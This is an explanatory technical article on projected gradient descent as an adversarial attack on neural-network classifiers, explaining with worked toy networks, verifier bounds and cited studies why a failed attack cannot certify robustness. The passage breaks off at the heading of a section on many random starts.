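# Why projected gradient descent finds only local maxima of the loss and cannot certify that no adversarial example exists

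## The robustness claim, and what an attack and a proof each say about it

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method of searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a neural network gets right in their original form but wrong after a slight alteration. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after an attacker shifts each pixel by an amount too small to see. PGD searches for such a shift in repeated small steps that each raise a numerical measure of the network's error. Researchers use PGD to attack networks, to train networks that resist attack, and to estimate how often an attacker could succeed.

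The last of these uses has a known weakness, because PGD climbs from a starting point to a local maximum of the loss, and the loss may be higher elsewhere. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example that PGD finds by running the network on it. But if PGD finds none, the network may be robust, or the search may have missed one. Programs called verifiers instead try to prove that no adversarial example exists. Comparing the two kinds of result requires an exact definition of robustness.

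### Scores, loss and allowed changes

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values) and computes a score f_i(x) for each class i. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Training and attacks both rely on a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct class y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which in terms of the scores is

L(x, y) = log(1 + Σ exp(f_i(x) − f_y(x))), with the sum over all wrong classes i.

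The loss is near zero when the correct class is far ahead and grows as wrong classes catch up.

A claim of robustness also needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Most of the literature studies an attacker whose goal is to cause any misclassification and who knows everything about the network, including its weights. This attacker's capabilities take the form of a perturbation set B, the set of all changed inputs the attacker may submit.

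The most common perturbation set is the l-infinity ball, which contains every input x' whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel of brightness 0.5 may move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The set is a cube centred on x, with one dimension for each pixel. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also require the altered image to remain a valid image, so a pixel at 0.05 may darken only to 0.

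Real attackers have no reason to stay inside such a cube, and Carlini and colleagues call this threat model highly limited. They defend it because it makes robustness a well-defined quantity. They also think a network that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though withstanding the small changes doesn't imply that it will withstand the realistic ones. Unless a robustness claim states the set of allowed images, it is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole image.

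### Robustness at one input

The margin function reduces the question to a single number. For a changed input x', let

g(x') = (highest score of any wrong class at x') − (score of the correct class at x').

The network classifies x' correctly when g(x') is negative and wrongly when it is positive. Some papers equivalently subtract in the other order. For example, *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, minimizes the correct score minus the wrong one.

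The network is robust at x if g\*, the maximum of g over the perturbation set B, is below zero. This is a claim about every point of B, so a single point where g exceeds zero is enough to refute it. A maximum of exactly zero means a tie between two classes, which papers treat in different ways. Under the common convention, an adversarial example exists only for an input that the network classifies correctly to begin with, though Carlini and colleagues note that some papers drop this condition.

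The two claims therefore need very different evidence. B contains infinitely many points, so finding that the network answers correctly on a finite list of them doesn't prove that it does so on all of them. Even a long list can be weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

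For a linear classifier, the maximum is easy to compute because it has a formula. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, recall the classic result that if g is linear with weights w, its maximum over the l-infinity ball is g(x) plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker reaches it by moving every coordinate by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. Suppose the input has two coordinates, with weights 2 and −1, and g(x) = −0.5. At ε = 0.1 the maximum is −0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = −0.2, so the classifier is robust. At ε = 0.2 the maximum is −0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = +0.1, so an adversarial example exists.

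A network with hidden layers has no comparable formula. Its margin function can have many separate peaks inside the cube, and finding the highest one is computationally intractable in general. In practice, researchers compute lower and upper bounds on g\*.

### A bound from below and a bound from above

Suppose an attack ends at some point a in B. Whatever route it took, g(a) cannot exceed the maximum over B, so g(a) is a lower bound on g\*. A relaxation replaces the original problem with an easier one that admits all the original possibilities and some impossible ones besides. Its maximum U can only be as large as g\* or larger, so U is an upper bound. Raghunathan and colleagues build their method on a chain of inequalities of this form:

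g(a) ≤ g\* ≤ U.

If g(a) is positive, then g\* is positive and a is an adversarial example. If U is negative, then g\* is negative and the calculation of U is a certificate, a proof that the network is robust at x. If g(a) ≤ 0 and U ≥ 0, the sign of g\* is unknown.

In the linear example, a weak attack and a loose upper bound can each fail to settle whether the classifier is robust. Suppose the attack moves only the first coordinate and the bound treats both weights as if they had size 2. At ε = 0.15, the attack reaches −0.5 + 0.15 × 2 = −0.2 and the bound is −0.5 + 0.15 × 4 = +0.1. At ε = 0.2, they are −0.1 and +0.3. In both cases the attack's value is below zero and the bound is above it, so these numbers alone can't distinguish the two cases. The true maximum is −0.05 at ε = 0.15, where the classifier is robust, and +0.1 at ε = 0.2, where it is not.

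Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, notes that a failed attack does not prove robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed. Zhang adds that a failed certificate may result from either an overly conservative bound or a real vulnerability that nobody has found.

PGD can also miss adversarial examples because it usually climbs the loss and not g itself. With two classes this makes no difference, because the loss rises and falls with g, but with ten classes it can. Suppose that at one point all nine wrong classes have logits 0.1 below the correct class's, and that at another a single wrong class has a logit 0.1 above it and the rest are far below. The loss is about 2.21 at the first point, which the network classifies correctly, and about 0.74 at the second, which is an adversarial example. An attack that maximised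 the loss over these two points would choose the first and miss the adversarial example. This case is contrived, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found many published evaluations whose loss was a poor proxy for misclassification, so that even a perfect optimiser could have missed adversarial examples.

### From one input to a test set

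Researchers usually summarise robustness as a share of a test set. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example in the perturbation set. Certified accuracy is the share with a certificate. Attacked accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after an attack.

If the certificates are valid, every certified input is robust. Every robust input also survives every attack, since there is nothing in its perturbation set for an attack to find. The certified inputs are thus a subset of the robust ones, and the robust ones are a subset of the survivors. Dividing the size of each group by the size of the test set gives

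certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, state the same interval and treat narrowing it as the goal of evaluation. The inequality also serves as a check. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy next to accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and points out that accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than certified accuracy. If it were lower on the same inputs and the same perturbation set, either the verifier issued a false certificate or the attack used a perturbation outside the set.

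Each test input ends up in one of four groups. The shares in the table come from an experiment by Tjeng and colleagues on a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network was adversarially trained with PGD, and the perturbation set was the l-infinity ball with ε = 0.1. The verifier had up to 1,200 seconds of solving time per image.

| Outcome | Evidence | Conclusion about g\* | Share of test images |
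|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified before any attack | g(x) > 0 at the original input | Positive | 0.96% |
| Broken | A changed input a in B with g(a) > 0 | Positive | 3.25% |
| Certified | An upper bound U < 0 | Negative | 92.79% |
| Undecided | No adversarial example and no certificate | Sign unknown | 3.00% |

Certified accuracy here is 92.79%. Adding the undecided images, which are 3% of the test set, gives an upper bound of 95.79%. True robust accuracy lies between these figures, since any number of the undecided images could be robust. PGD alone would have given an upper bound of 95.90%, because it missed adversarial examples that the verifier found for another 0.11% of the test set. PGD's error was small for this network, at least on the images whose robustness is known.

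Other brackets are far wider. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines text classifiers, including an ordinarily trained Mamba model whose robust accuracy is known only to lie between 0% and about 50%. The lower bound comes from certificates and the upper bound from attacks. These bounds are consistent with a true robust accuracy of either 2% or 45%.

Both bounds also depend on the tools. Maleki and Adibi applied a strong but computationally intensive verifier to an MNIST network and certified 22% of the inputs. Running a less intensive verifier first, and the original one only on the remaining inputs, raised the figure to 36% for the same network, against an upper bound of 48%. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect the limits of the verifier rather than the network, and a high attacked accuracy may reflect the limits of the attack.

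### Soundness and completeness

The inequality between the three accuracies assumed that certificates are valid. A verifier is sound if it never declares an input robust when an adversarial example exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it returns either a certificate or an adversarial example for every input. Verifiers that rely on relaxations alone are typically sound but incomplete, so their bounds can be too loose to prove a property that is true. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, calls this a "don't know" state.

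A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide every image only if it has no time limit. Tjeng and colleagues observe that with a limit it behaves like an incomplete one, which is why the table includes undecided images. The verifier would decide more of them with a longer limit.

The terminology varies between papers. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a verifier complete if it never rejects an input that is in fact robust. For a sound verifier that always finishes, this is nearly the same as settling every input. Meng and colleagues use "false negative" for a vulnerability that the verifier missed, which is a dangerous error, while Maleki and Adibi use it for a robust input that the verifier failed to certify, which is only a cautious one.

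*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an annual contest between verifiers handles these verdicts. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an answer of "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample must prove it, and the organisers check the claim by running the network on the submitted input. A false claim of robustness can therefore escape the penalty if no other tool finds a counterexample.

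An attack can serve as a crude verifier if we count every input it fails to break as robust. In Meng and colleagues' sense of the terms, this verifier is complete, because it rejects an input only after finding an adversarial example, but not sound, because it accepts every vulnerable input on which the attack fails.

For years researchers judged most proposed defences in essentially this way, and many that they judged robust were later broken. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven seemed robust because their gradients misled the attacks. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Two years later Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences, although nearly all of them had been tested against attacks designed specifically to defeat them.

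## Running projected gradient descent, and where it stops

PGD increases the loss in short steps and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. The usual reference is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which used PGD to attack networks and also trained networks on the altered inputs it produced. The method is called descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

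### The algorithm

The attacker has an input x with correct class y and a perturbation set B, and chooses a step size α and a maximum number of steps T.

1. Start at a point x_0 in B, either the original input or a random point.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point x_t. For each coordinate of the input, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases.
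3. Add α to every coordinate with a positive gradient and subtract α from every coordinate with a negative one. Leave coordinates with zero gradient alone.
4. Replace the result with the nearest point of B. This is the projection.
5. Run the network on the new point. If the network misclassifies it, stop and report an adversarial example. Otherwise go back to line 2, unless T steps have passed.

Lines 2 to 4 amount to the update

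x_{t+1} = Π_B(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))),

where Π_B is the projection and ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

For the l-infinity ball, the projection treats each coordinate separately. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a pixel that started at 0.5 has reached 0.59. An upward step of 0.025 would move it to 0.615, and the projection returns it to 0.6. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the projection is also manageable for two other common distances, l1 and l2. For most other distances it has no formula, and existing PGD methods don't apply.

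Some implementations omit line 5. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that three widely used attack libraries run all T steps without checking whether they have already succeeded. This wastes time, and a program that tests only the final point can miss an adversarial example that it reached earlier and then moved away from.

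### When a single step is enough

For a two-class linear classifier, one step finds the exact worst case. The gradient of g consists of the weights and is the same everywhere, so a sign step of size ε from the original input lands on the corner of the l-infinity ball where g is highest.

In the earlier two-coordinate example at ε = 0.15, the step ends at the true maximum of −0.05. Since no point in the ball has a higher value, the failed attack proves that the classifier is robust. With more than two classes, the attacker needs one such step for each wrong class, because each class has its own weights.

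*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) makes this point about logistic regression, a linear classifier, and the one-step attack it calls the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On a classifier that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

The proof of robustness in the linear case depends on the classifier being linear, which the attack does not establish. In a network with hidden layers, the gradient changes with the input, so a linear approximation is reliable only near the point where the attacker computed it. PGD therefore takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Each step exactly maximizes the linear approximation of the loss within a small cube of half-width α around the current point.

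Using the sign also keeps the step size independent of the size of the gradient, which is often tiny. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared sign steps with steps proportional to the gradient, tuning the step size for each. They attacked an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. After one step, the raw gradient was the stronger attack, reducing the network's accuracy under attack to 58.74%, compared with 65.51% for the sign. From the fourth step on, the sign was stronger, and after seven steps accuracy was 43.19% with the sign and 44.54% with the raw gradient. By then the sign steps had pushed 86.9% of pixel values to the edge of their allowed range, compared with 59.1% for the raw steps.

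Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage of the sign to this larger movement, but movement can't be the whole explanation. One of their variants uses the raw gradient but projects the perturbation only when evaluating the network, so the stored perturbation can grow past the bound. It reached 42.88% with 70.6% of values at the edge.

### Loss, step size and number of steps

Most attackers use the cross-entropy loss, although it can be higher at a correctly classified point than at an adversarial example, as described in the previous section. Mądry and colleagues also tried a loss based on the difference between class scores. It made little difference on their CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy under attack was 46.8% after 30 steps, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy. Other networks are more sensitive to the choice of loss, and a later section covers losses and step-size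 rules that adapt to the network.

The number of steps matters partly because the l-infinity ball is 2ε wide in every coordinate, so a run can cross it only if the step size times the number of steps is at least 2ε. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, observe that 12 steps of ε/6 are enough to reach the surface from any starting point if the gradient keeps its direction. They found little or no benefit from training against longer attacks.

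Some of the attacks that Mądry and colleagues ran were too short to cross the full range of allowed changes. On MNIST, they used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.4 within a range 0.6 wide. When they raised the number of steps to 100, the same network's accuracy under attack fell from 93.2% to 91.8%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the accuracy of a single network fell from 50.0% with seven steps of size 2 to 45.8% with twenty steps.

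Doldo and colleagues follow a common recommendation to allow 1,000 steps, with a step size of ε/4. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. They estimate that attacking the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, takes as many passes as training on it for 100 epochs. Most of these passes are on images that the attack never breaks. Across twelve robust networks, the images that PGD broke needed a median of two or three steps and a mean below eight, though they note that some images can need thousands.

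It is therefore hard to choose a number of steps that suits every image. Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from the AutoAttack suite, one of them a variant of PGD, for longer than the suite's default. On 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 ImageNet images, the attacks often found their best values after the default limit, and even limits of 500 and 1,000 steps were sometimes too low. Liang and colleagues criticise the common practice of stopping at a preset number of steps without checking whether the search has settled.

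### Two networks with the same run

Even a search that has settled can miss an adversarial example, as two very small networks show. Both have a single input, which starts at 0 and may range over [−1, 1]. Both consist of ReLU units, a standard component that returns its input when the input is positive and returns zero otherwise. Their margin functions are

A: g(x) = −1 + 0.5 ReLU(0.6 − x) + 12 ReLU(x − 0.8) − 24 ReLU(x − 0.9)

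B: g(x) = −1 + 0.5 ReLU(0.6 − x).

Of the two classes, the correct one has a constant score of 0 and the wrong one has the score g(x), so increasing the loss is the same as increasing g.

With a step size of 0.25, PGD produces the following run on both networks.

| Step | x | g(x) | Slope of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.700 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.575 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.450 | −0.5 |
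| 3 | −0.75 | −0.325 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.200 | −0.5 |

The slope is negative, so every step goes left. A fifth step would move the point to −1.25, but the projection would return it to −1. The attack stops at g = −0.2 without finding an adversarial example.

This is the right answer for network B. Its margin function never rises as x increases, so its highest value is the −0.2 at the left end, and B is robust. But network A has a narrow peak on the right. At x = 0.9 the third term contributes 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 and the fourth is still zero, so g = −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, and 0.9 is an adversarial example. The function is positive from about 0.883 to 0.917, which is one sixtieth of the allowed range.

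### The condition for stopping

PGD stopped at −1 even though the slope there is not zero. Inside the perturbation set, an ordinary maximum of a smooth function has zero gradient, but on a box the bounds can also hold the input in place. The update leaves a point unchanged exactly when every coordinate satisfies one of these conditions:

- its gradient is zero;
- its gradient is positive and the coordinate is at its upper bound;
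- its gradient is negative and the coordinate is at its lower bound.

Such a point is a stationary point. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) derives the same condition for an idealised attack in which the input moves continuously instead of in steps.

If the gradient is nonzero in every coordinate and each coordinate's bound blocks movement in the direction that raises the loss, the point is a local maximum, because any small allowed move goes against the gradient and lowers the loss. The point −1 is such a maximum in both networks. If the gradient is zero in some coordinates, the condition does not guarantee that the point is a local maximum.

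Between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, both networks have a plateau where g = −1, and PGD started at 0.7 doesn't move. Points inside the plateau are local maxima only in the trivial sense that no nearby point is higher, and −1 is actually the lowest value of g on the whole range. For network A, x = 0.8 isn't a local maximum even in this sense, because points just to the right have higher values. PGD still stops there because most software sets the gradient of a ReLU unit to zero at the point where it switches on.

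Projected gradient descent can also stop at a saddle point. Suppose that near the centre of the box the loss is u × v, the product of two coordinates. At u = v = 0 both partial derivatives are zero, so an attack that starts at that point stays there, even though raising both coordinates together would raise the loss.

A random start makes it unlikely that an attack begins exactly on a saddle point, but the attack can still converge to one. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that gradient descent without constraints, with a random start and a suitable constant step size, does not converge to a saddle point if the surface curves downwards in some direction there. Projection removes this guarantee. *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (Nouiehed, Lee and Razaviyayn, 2018) constructs a function of two variables, to be minimised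 under one linear constraint, with a saddle point at the origin. The allowed region contains lower points right next to the origin, but for any constant step size below 2/3 there is a small square of starting points next to (0.5, −0.5) from which every run converges to the origin. A random start therefore has a positive probability of ending at the saddle point.

Their method uses the gradient itself rather than its sign, and their function is not a neural network, so the example doesn't indicate how often attacks end at such a saddle. It does mean that the general theory cannot rule out that outcome. Nouiehed and colleagues also prove that testing for second-order stationarity, a curvature condition that excludes saddles of this kind, is NP-hard even with linear constraints, so no known efficient method works in every case. The claim that PGD finds local maxima is therefore stronger than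 the theory supports.

### When the steps never settle

With a fixed step size, PGD also may not reach a stationary point. Suppose PGD starts at 0.85 in network A, on the slope that leads up to the adversarial examples. The gradient there is +12, so a step of 0.25 takes the input past the peak to 1.1, and the projection returns it to 1.0. The gradient at 1.0 is −12, so the next step leads to 0.75, on the plateau, where the gradient is zero and the attack stops, with g having fallen from −0.4 to −1.

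With a step of 0.1, the attack moves from 0.85 to 0.95, where the gradient is negative, and then back to 0.85. It alternates between these two points for as long as it runs. At both points g = −0.4, and the attack never lands on the adversarial example halfway between them, at 0.9. A step of 0.05 from the same start would have reached that peak in one move.

Doldo and colleagues found that such cycles are common in real attacks. Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to an earlier point repeats from there. The cycles they observed were on the boundary of the ball and often had just two points. One plausible explanation is that the loss is higher outside the ball, so the projection holds some coordinates at their bounds while the others overshoot back and forth.

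They used this to stop runs that could no longer succeed. On eight of their twelve networks, the median failed run had revisited a point within 90 steps (coming to rest counts as revisiting). On two others, most failed runs reached the limit of 1,000 steps without visiting any point twice. Stopping at the first repetition gives exactly the same attacked accuracy as running to the limit, with up to 96% fewer steps.

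The paper describes cycling as typical of robust inputs. But a cycle proves only that this particular run can never succeed. In network A, the run cycles between 0.85 and 0.95, and an adversarial example lies between those two values.

### What is proved about convergence

Nouiehed and colleagues report a theorem that projected gradient descent, on functions with many peaks, comes within a tolerance τ of satisfying the stationarity condition in a number of steps proportional to 1/τ². Making the tolerance ten times smaller can thus take a hundred times as many steps.

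The theorem assumes steps proportional to the gradient, while the attack takes steps of fixed length. The theorem also assumes a smooth function, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU units make the loss of a typical network non-smooth. Their case that PGD maximises the loss well is experimental. They found many widely separated local maxima with similar loss values, but they state that this does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher values.

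Since no theorem guarantees that an attack has converged, Wang and colleagues proposed a way to measure it. Their First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC) is

c(x_t) = max over x' in B of ⟨x' − x_t, ∇L(x_t)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching coordinates. This is the largest increase in loss that any move within B would bring if the gradient stayed the same everywhere. For the l-infinity ball around x it has the closed form

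c(x_t) = ε‖∇L(x_t)‖₁ − ⟨x_t − x, ∇L(x_t)⟩,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The formula splits into one term per coordinate: the absolute size of the gradient times the distance left to the bound in the gradient's direction. No term is negative, so c is zero exactly when every coordinate has zero gradient or has reached that bound. In the run on networks A and B, with g in place of the loss, c falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.25 at x = −0.5 and to zero at x = −1.

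To test the measure, Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD and sorted the resulting images into 20 groups by their value of c. Groups with lower values had higher losses and lower accuracy, in a roughly linear relation. They also followed 20 images through the attack. For every image, c fell towards zero, but the losses levelled off at widely different values, so the loss is a poor indicator of whether an attack has finished.

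A value of c that stays above zero is a warning sign. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) considers a one-dimensional input and an attack with enough steps to reach the bound. If c is still positive at the end, the gradient must have changed direction, since otherwise the attack would have reached the bound. The gradient changes direction in this way when PGD alternates between 0.85 and 0.95 in network A.

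A c of zero does not guarantee a global maximum, because c depends on the gradient at a single point. At x = −1 in network A, c is exactly zero even though there is an adversarial example at 0.9. Wang and colleagues prove that small values of c lead to successful adversarial training, but they assume that the loss is strongly concave within each ball. A strongly concave function has only one peak, so any stationary point is the global maximum. Network A violates this assumption, and so do the real networks in which Mądry and colleagues found separate maxima.

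### Why the run cannot settle the question

Networks A and B differ only in the terms 12 ReLU(x − 0.8) and −24 ReLU(x − 0.9), which are both zero for every x up to 0.8. The run from 0 to −1 stayed well below 0.8, so it produced the same points, values and gradients on both networks. Anything computed from that record, including the final loss and the value of c, is also the same for both. A rule that uses only this record must therefore give both networks the same verdict. A verdict of "robust" would be right for B but wrong for A, so a rule that is never wrong must leave both undecided.

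Taking more steps doesn't help because the attack has stopped moving, and smaller steps don't help because PGD from 0 moves left whatever the step size. A different starting point could succeed, and the next section covers the odds of choosing one. But whatever points we check, we can construct a pair of networks like A and B around them.

The construction works in any number of dimensions. Suppose that a search has evaluated a network at finitely many points of B and found no adversarial example. Choose a point p in B that is not among them, and choose a radius r smaller than the distance from p to the nearest of them, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Then take the wrong class with the highest score at p and add to its score the term

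ReLU(H − (H/r) · Σ|x'_i − p_i|).

This term equals H at p, falls steadily to zero at distance r and stays zero beyond that. The result is still a ReLU network, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Every value and gradient that the search computed is unchanged, but the new network misclassifies p if H is larger than the correct class's lead there.

Lovison's *Global Search Perspectives for Multiobjective Optimization* restates a general theorem by Stephens and Baritompa about deterministic searches that use only local information, meaning information that depends on the function only at and around the sampled points. Examples are function values, derivatives, and the steepest slope between any two samples. The theorem covers classes of functions flexible enough that a function can be changed in one small region and nowhere else. On such a class, a search is sure to approach the global maximum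 of every function only if, when run forever, it would come arbitrarily close to every point of the domain, which no finite run does.

The argument applies to PGD. Although PGD is a white-box attack, which requires the network's weights, it uses them only to compute outputs and gradients at the points it visits.

A failed attack is good evidence of robustness if training rarely produces networks with narrow, isolated peaks in the loss, but that claim needs its own support, and there are known exceptions. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network that seemed robust at ε = 0.1 on an image of a handwritten eight. PGD with 200 steps and ten random starts found no adversarial example, but an exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network read the image as a two.

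Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, report a similar pattern for other gradient-based attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error. For 50 MNIST images, they compared the changes these attacks found with the provably smallest ones. In the two best combinations of attack and network, the attacks came close to the optimum on about 70% of the images and clearly missed it on the rest, where the changes they found were up to about 45% larger than necessary.

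### Further knowledge of the function

Both the spike construction and the theorem assume that the search has no other information about the function. Törn likewise writes in *Global Optimization* that one cannot judge the quality of a solution after a given number of steps without additional information or assumptions. For the linear classifier, the additional information was its linearity, which made one failed step sufficient for a proof.

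A limit on how steep the function can be can also certify a network. *Deterministic approaches for solving practical black-box global optimization problems* (2015) describes such limits as an effective tool for estimating a global optimum from a limited number of evaluations. Suppose someone has proved that the slope of g in network B never exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. At the starting point g = −0.7, and no allowed input is more than 1 away, so g cannot exceed −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2, which certifies the network with a single evaluation. For network A the smallest valid limit is 12, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 11.3, which is too high to certify it. The limit has to come from the weights, since every slope that the PGD run measured was −0.5 in both networks.

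Croce and Hein explain that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. On [−1, 1], network A has four of these regions, with boundaries at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the PGD run visited only the first. A linear function reaches its maximum over an interval at an endpoint, so evaluating g at the three boundaries and at −1 and 1 would have revealed the adversarial example. But in general the number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network, and checking them all soon becomes infeasible.

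## Repeating the attack from random starting points

PGD misses the adversarial examples of network A when it starts at 0, but finds one when it starts at 0.85 with a small enough step. Attackers therefore usually run PGD several times, from points drawn uniformly at random from the perturbation set, and count an input as broken if any run succeeds. How much this helps depends on the share of starting points that lead PGD to an adversarial example.

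### The chance that every start misses

Call this share p. One random start misses with probability 1 − p, so k independent starts all miss with probability

(1 − p)^k.

In network A, PGD with very short steps reaches the peak at 0.9 from any start between 0.8 and 1. This interval is a tenth of the allowed range, so p is 10%. Ten random starts all miss the peak about 35% of the time, and a 99% chance of reaching it requires 44 starts. For small p, the number of starts needed for a 99% chance is about 4.6/p.

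The share p depends on the attack as well as the network. Longer steps can overshoot the peak, so p falls to about 3.3% with a step of 0.1. With a step of 0.25, p is zero, so restarting doesn't help. The attack could then succeed only by testing the starting points, since one in sixty of them is already an adversarial example.

In higher dimensions p can be far smaller. Suppose an attack succeeds only if each of d coordinates starts in one particular tenth of its range. Then p = 10^−d. With three such coordinates, a 99% chance of success takes about 4,600 starts, and with ten it takes about 46 billion. Restarts may still work on an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, because the gradient may move most pixels to the right values from any starting point, and only the remaining pixels count towards d.

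The gradient does not guide a run towards the spike constructed in the previous section. With d coordinates, a spike of radius r fills at most (r/ε)^d / d! of the l-infinity ball. For ten coordinates and r = ε/2, that is about one part in 3.7 billion. A run finds the spike only if it starts inside this region or happens to step into it.

### What a series of failures rules out

Attackers don't know p in advance, but a series of failures limits how large it can plausibly be. If k starts all miss, we can reject, at the 95% confidence level, any value of p that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^k = 0.05 gives

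p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, p is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

The approximation is poor for small k. By the exact formula, p could still be as high as 63% after three failures. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which compares two types of image model, used three random starts per input to check its earlier PGD results. The attacks succeeded more often, but the comparison between the models came out the same. Three starts may be enough for a comparison like this, but they are weak evidence that any particular surviving input is robust.

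Even with many starts, the rule bounds only the size of the basin of attraction from which this attack succeeds and does not show whether such a basin exists. Concluding that an input is robust requires assuming that any adversarial example would have a basin larger than 3/k, and the failed runs provide no evidence for that assumption.

The same gap affects attacked accuracy. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, all correctly classified. Of these, 800 are robust, 100 have adversarial examples with p = 10%, and 100 have adversarial examples with p = 10^−10. True robust accuracy is 80%, and the expected results of the attack are as follows.

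| Random starts per image | Expected attacked accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 93.5% |
| 44 | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.0% |

The figures level off at 90% because the attack has already succeeded on the images with large basins and has almost no chance on the others. Adversarial examples remain to be found, but the table alone does not show this.

With unlimited restarts, the attack would eventually break those too. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously with the input, so a point where g is above zero is surrounded by other points where g is above zero. These points fill a small but positive share of the perturbation set, so a random start will eventually land on one. If the program tests its starting points, p is therefore above zero for every vulnerable input.

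### How much restarts have added

Restarts have lowered real networks' accuracy under attack by a few percentage points. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network from 20 random starts instead of one, its accuracy fell from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps per run, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100 steps.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) gives a case where restarts lowered measured accuracy much more than extra steps did. Increasing the attack to 100 steps, without restarts, lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then attacked it with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9%. Mosbach used only 1,000 test images, but the standard error is about 1.6 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole 4.3-point drop.

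Each extra start takes about as much computation as the first, but the attacker needs to repeat the attack only on inputs that no earlier start has broken. Better starting points can help the restarts find more adversarial examples. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) picks a random direction in the space of class scores, moves the input so that its scores change in that direction, and starts PGD from there. The first such start was sometimes worse than a uniformly random one, but over many restarts the method broke more images. A tuned version consistently beat the best earlier attack after 20 restarts on CIFAR-10, but only after 1,000 on MNIST. This suggests that some of the MNIST images had values of p well below 1%.

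An attack can also vary its search without restarting. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) tested an attack whose steps change direction more than PGD's. The attack's success rate was almost the same with five runs of 100 steps as with one run of 500.

### A hundred thousand starts per image

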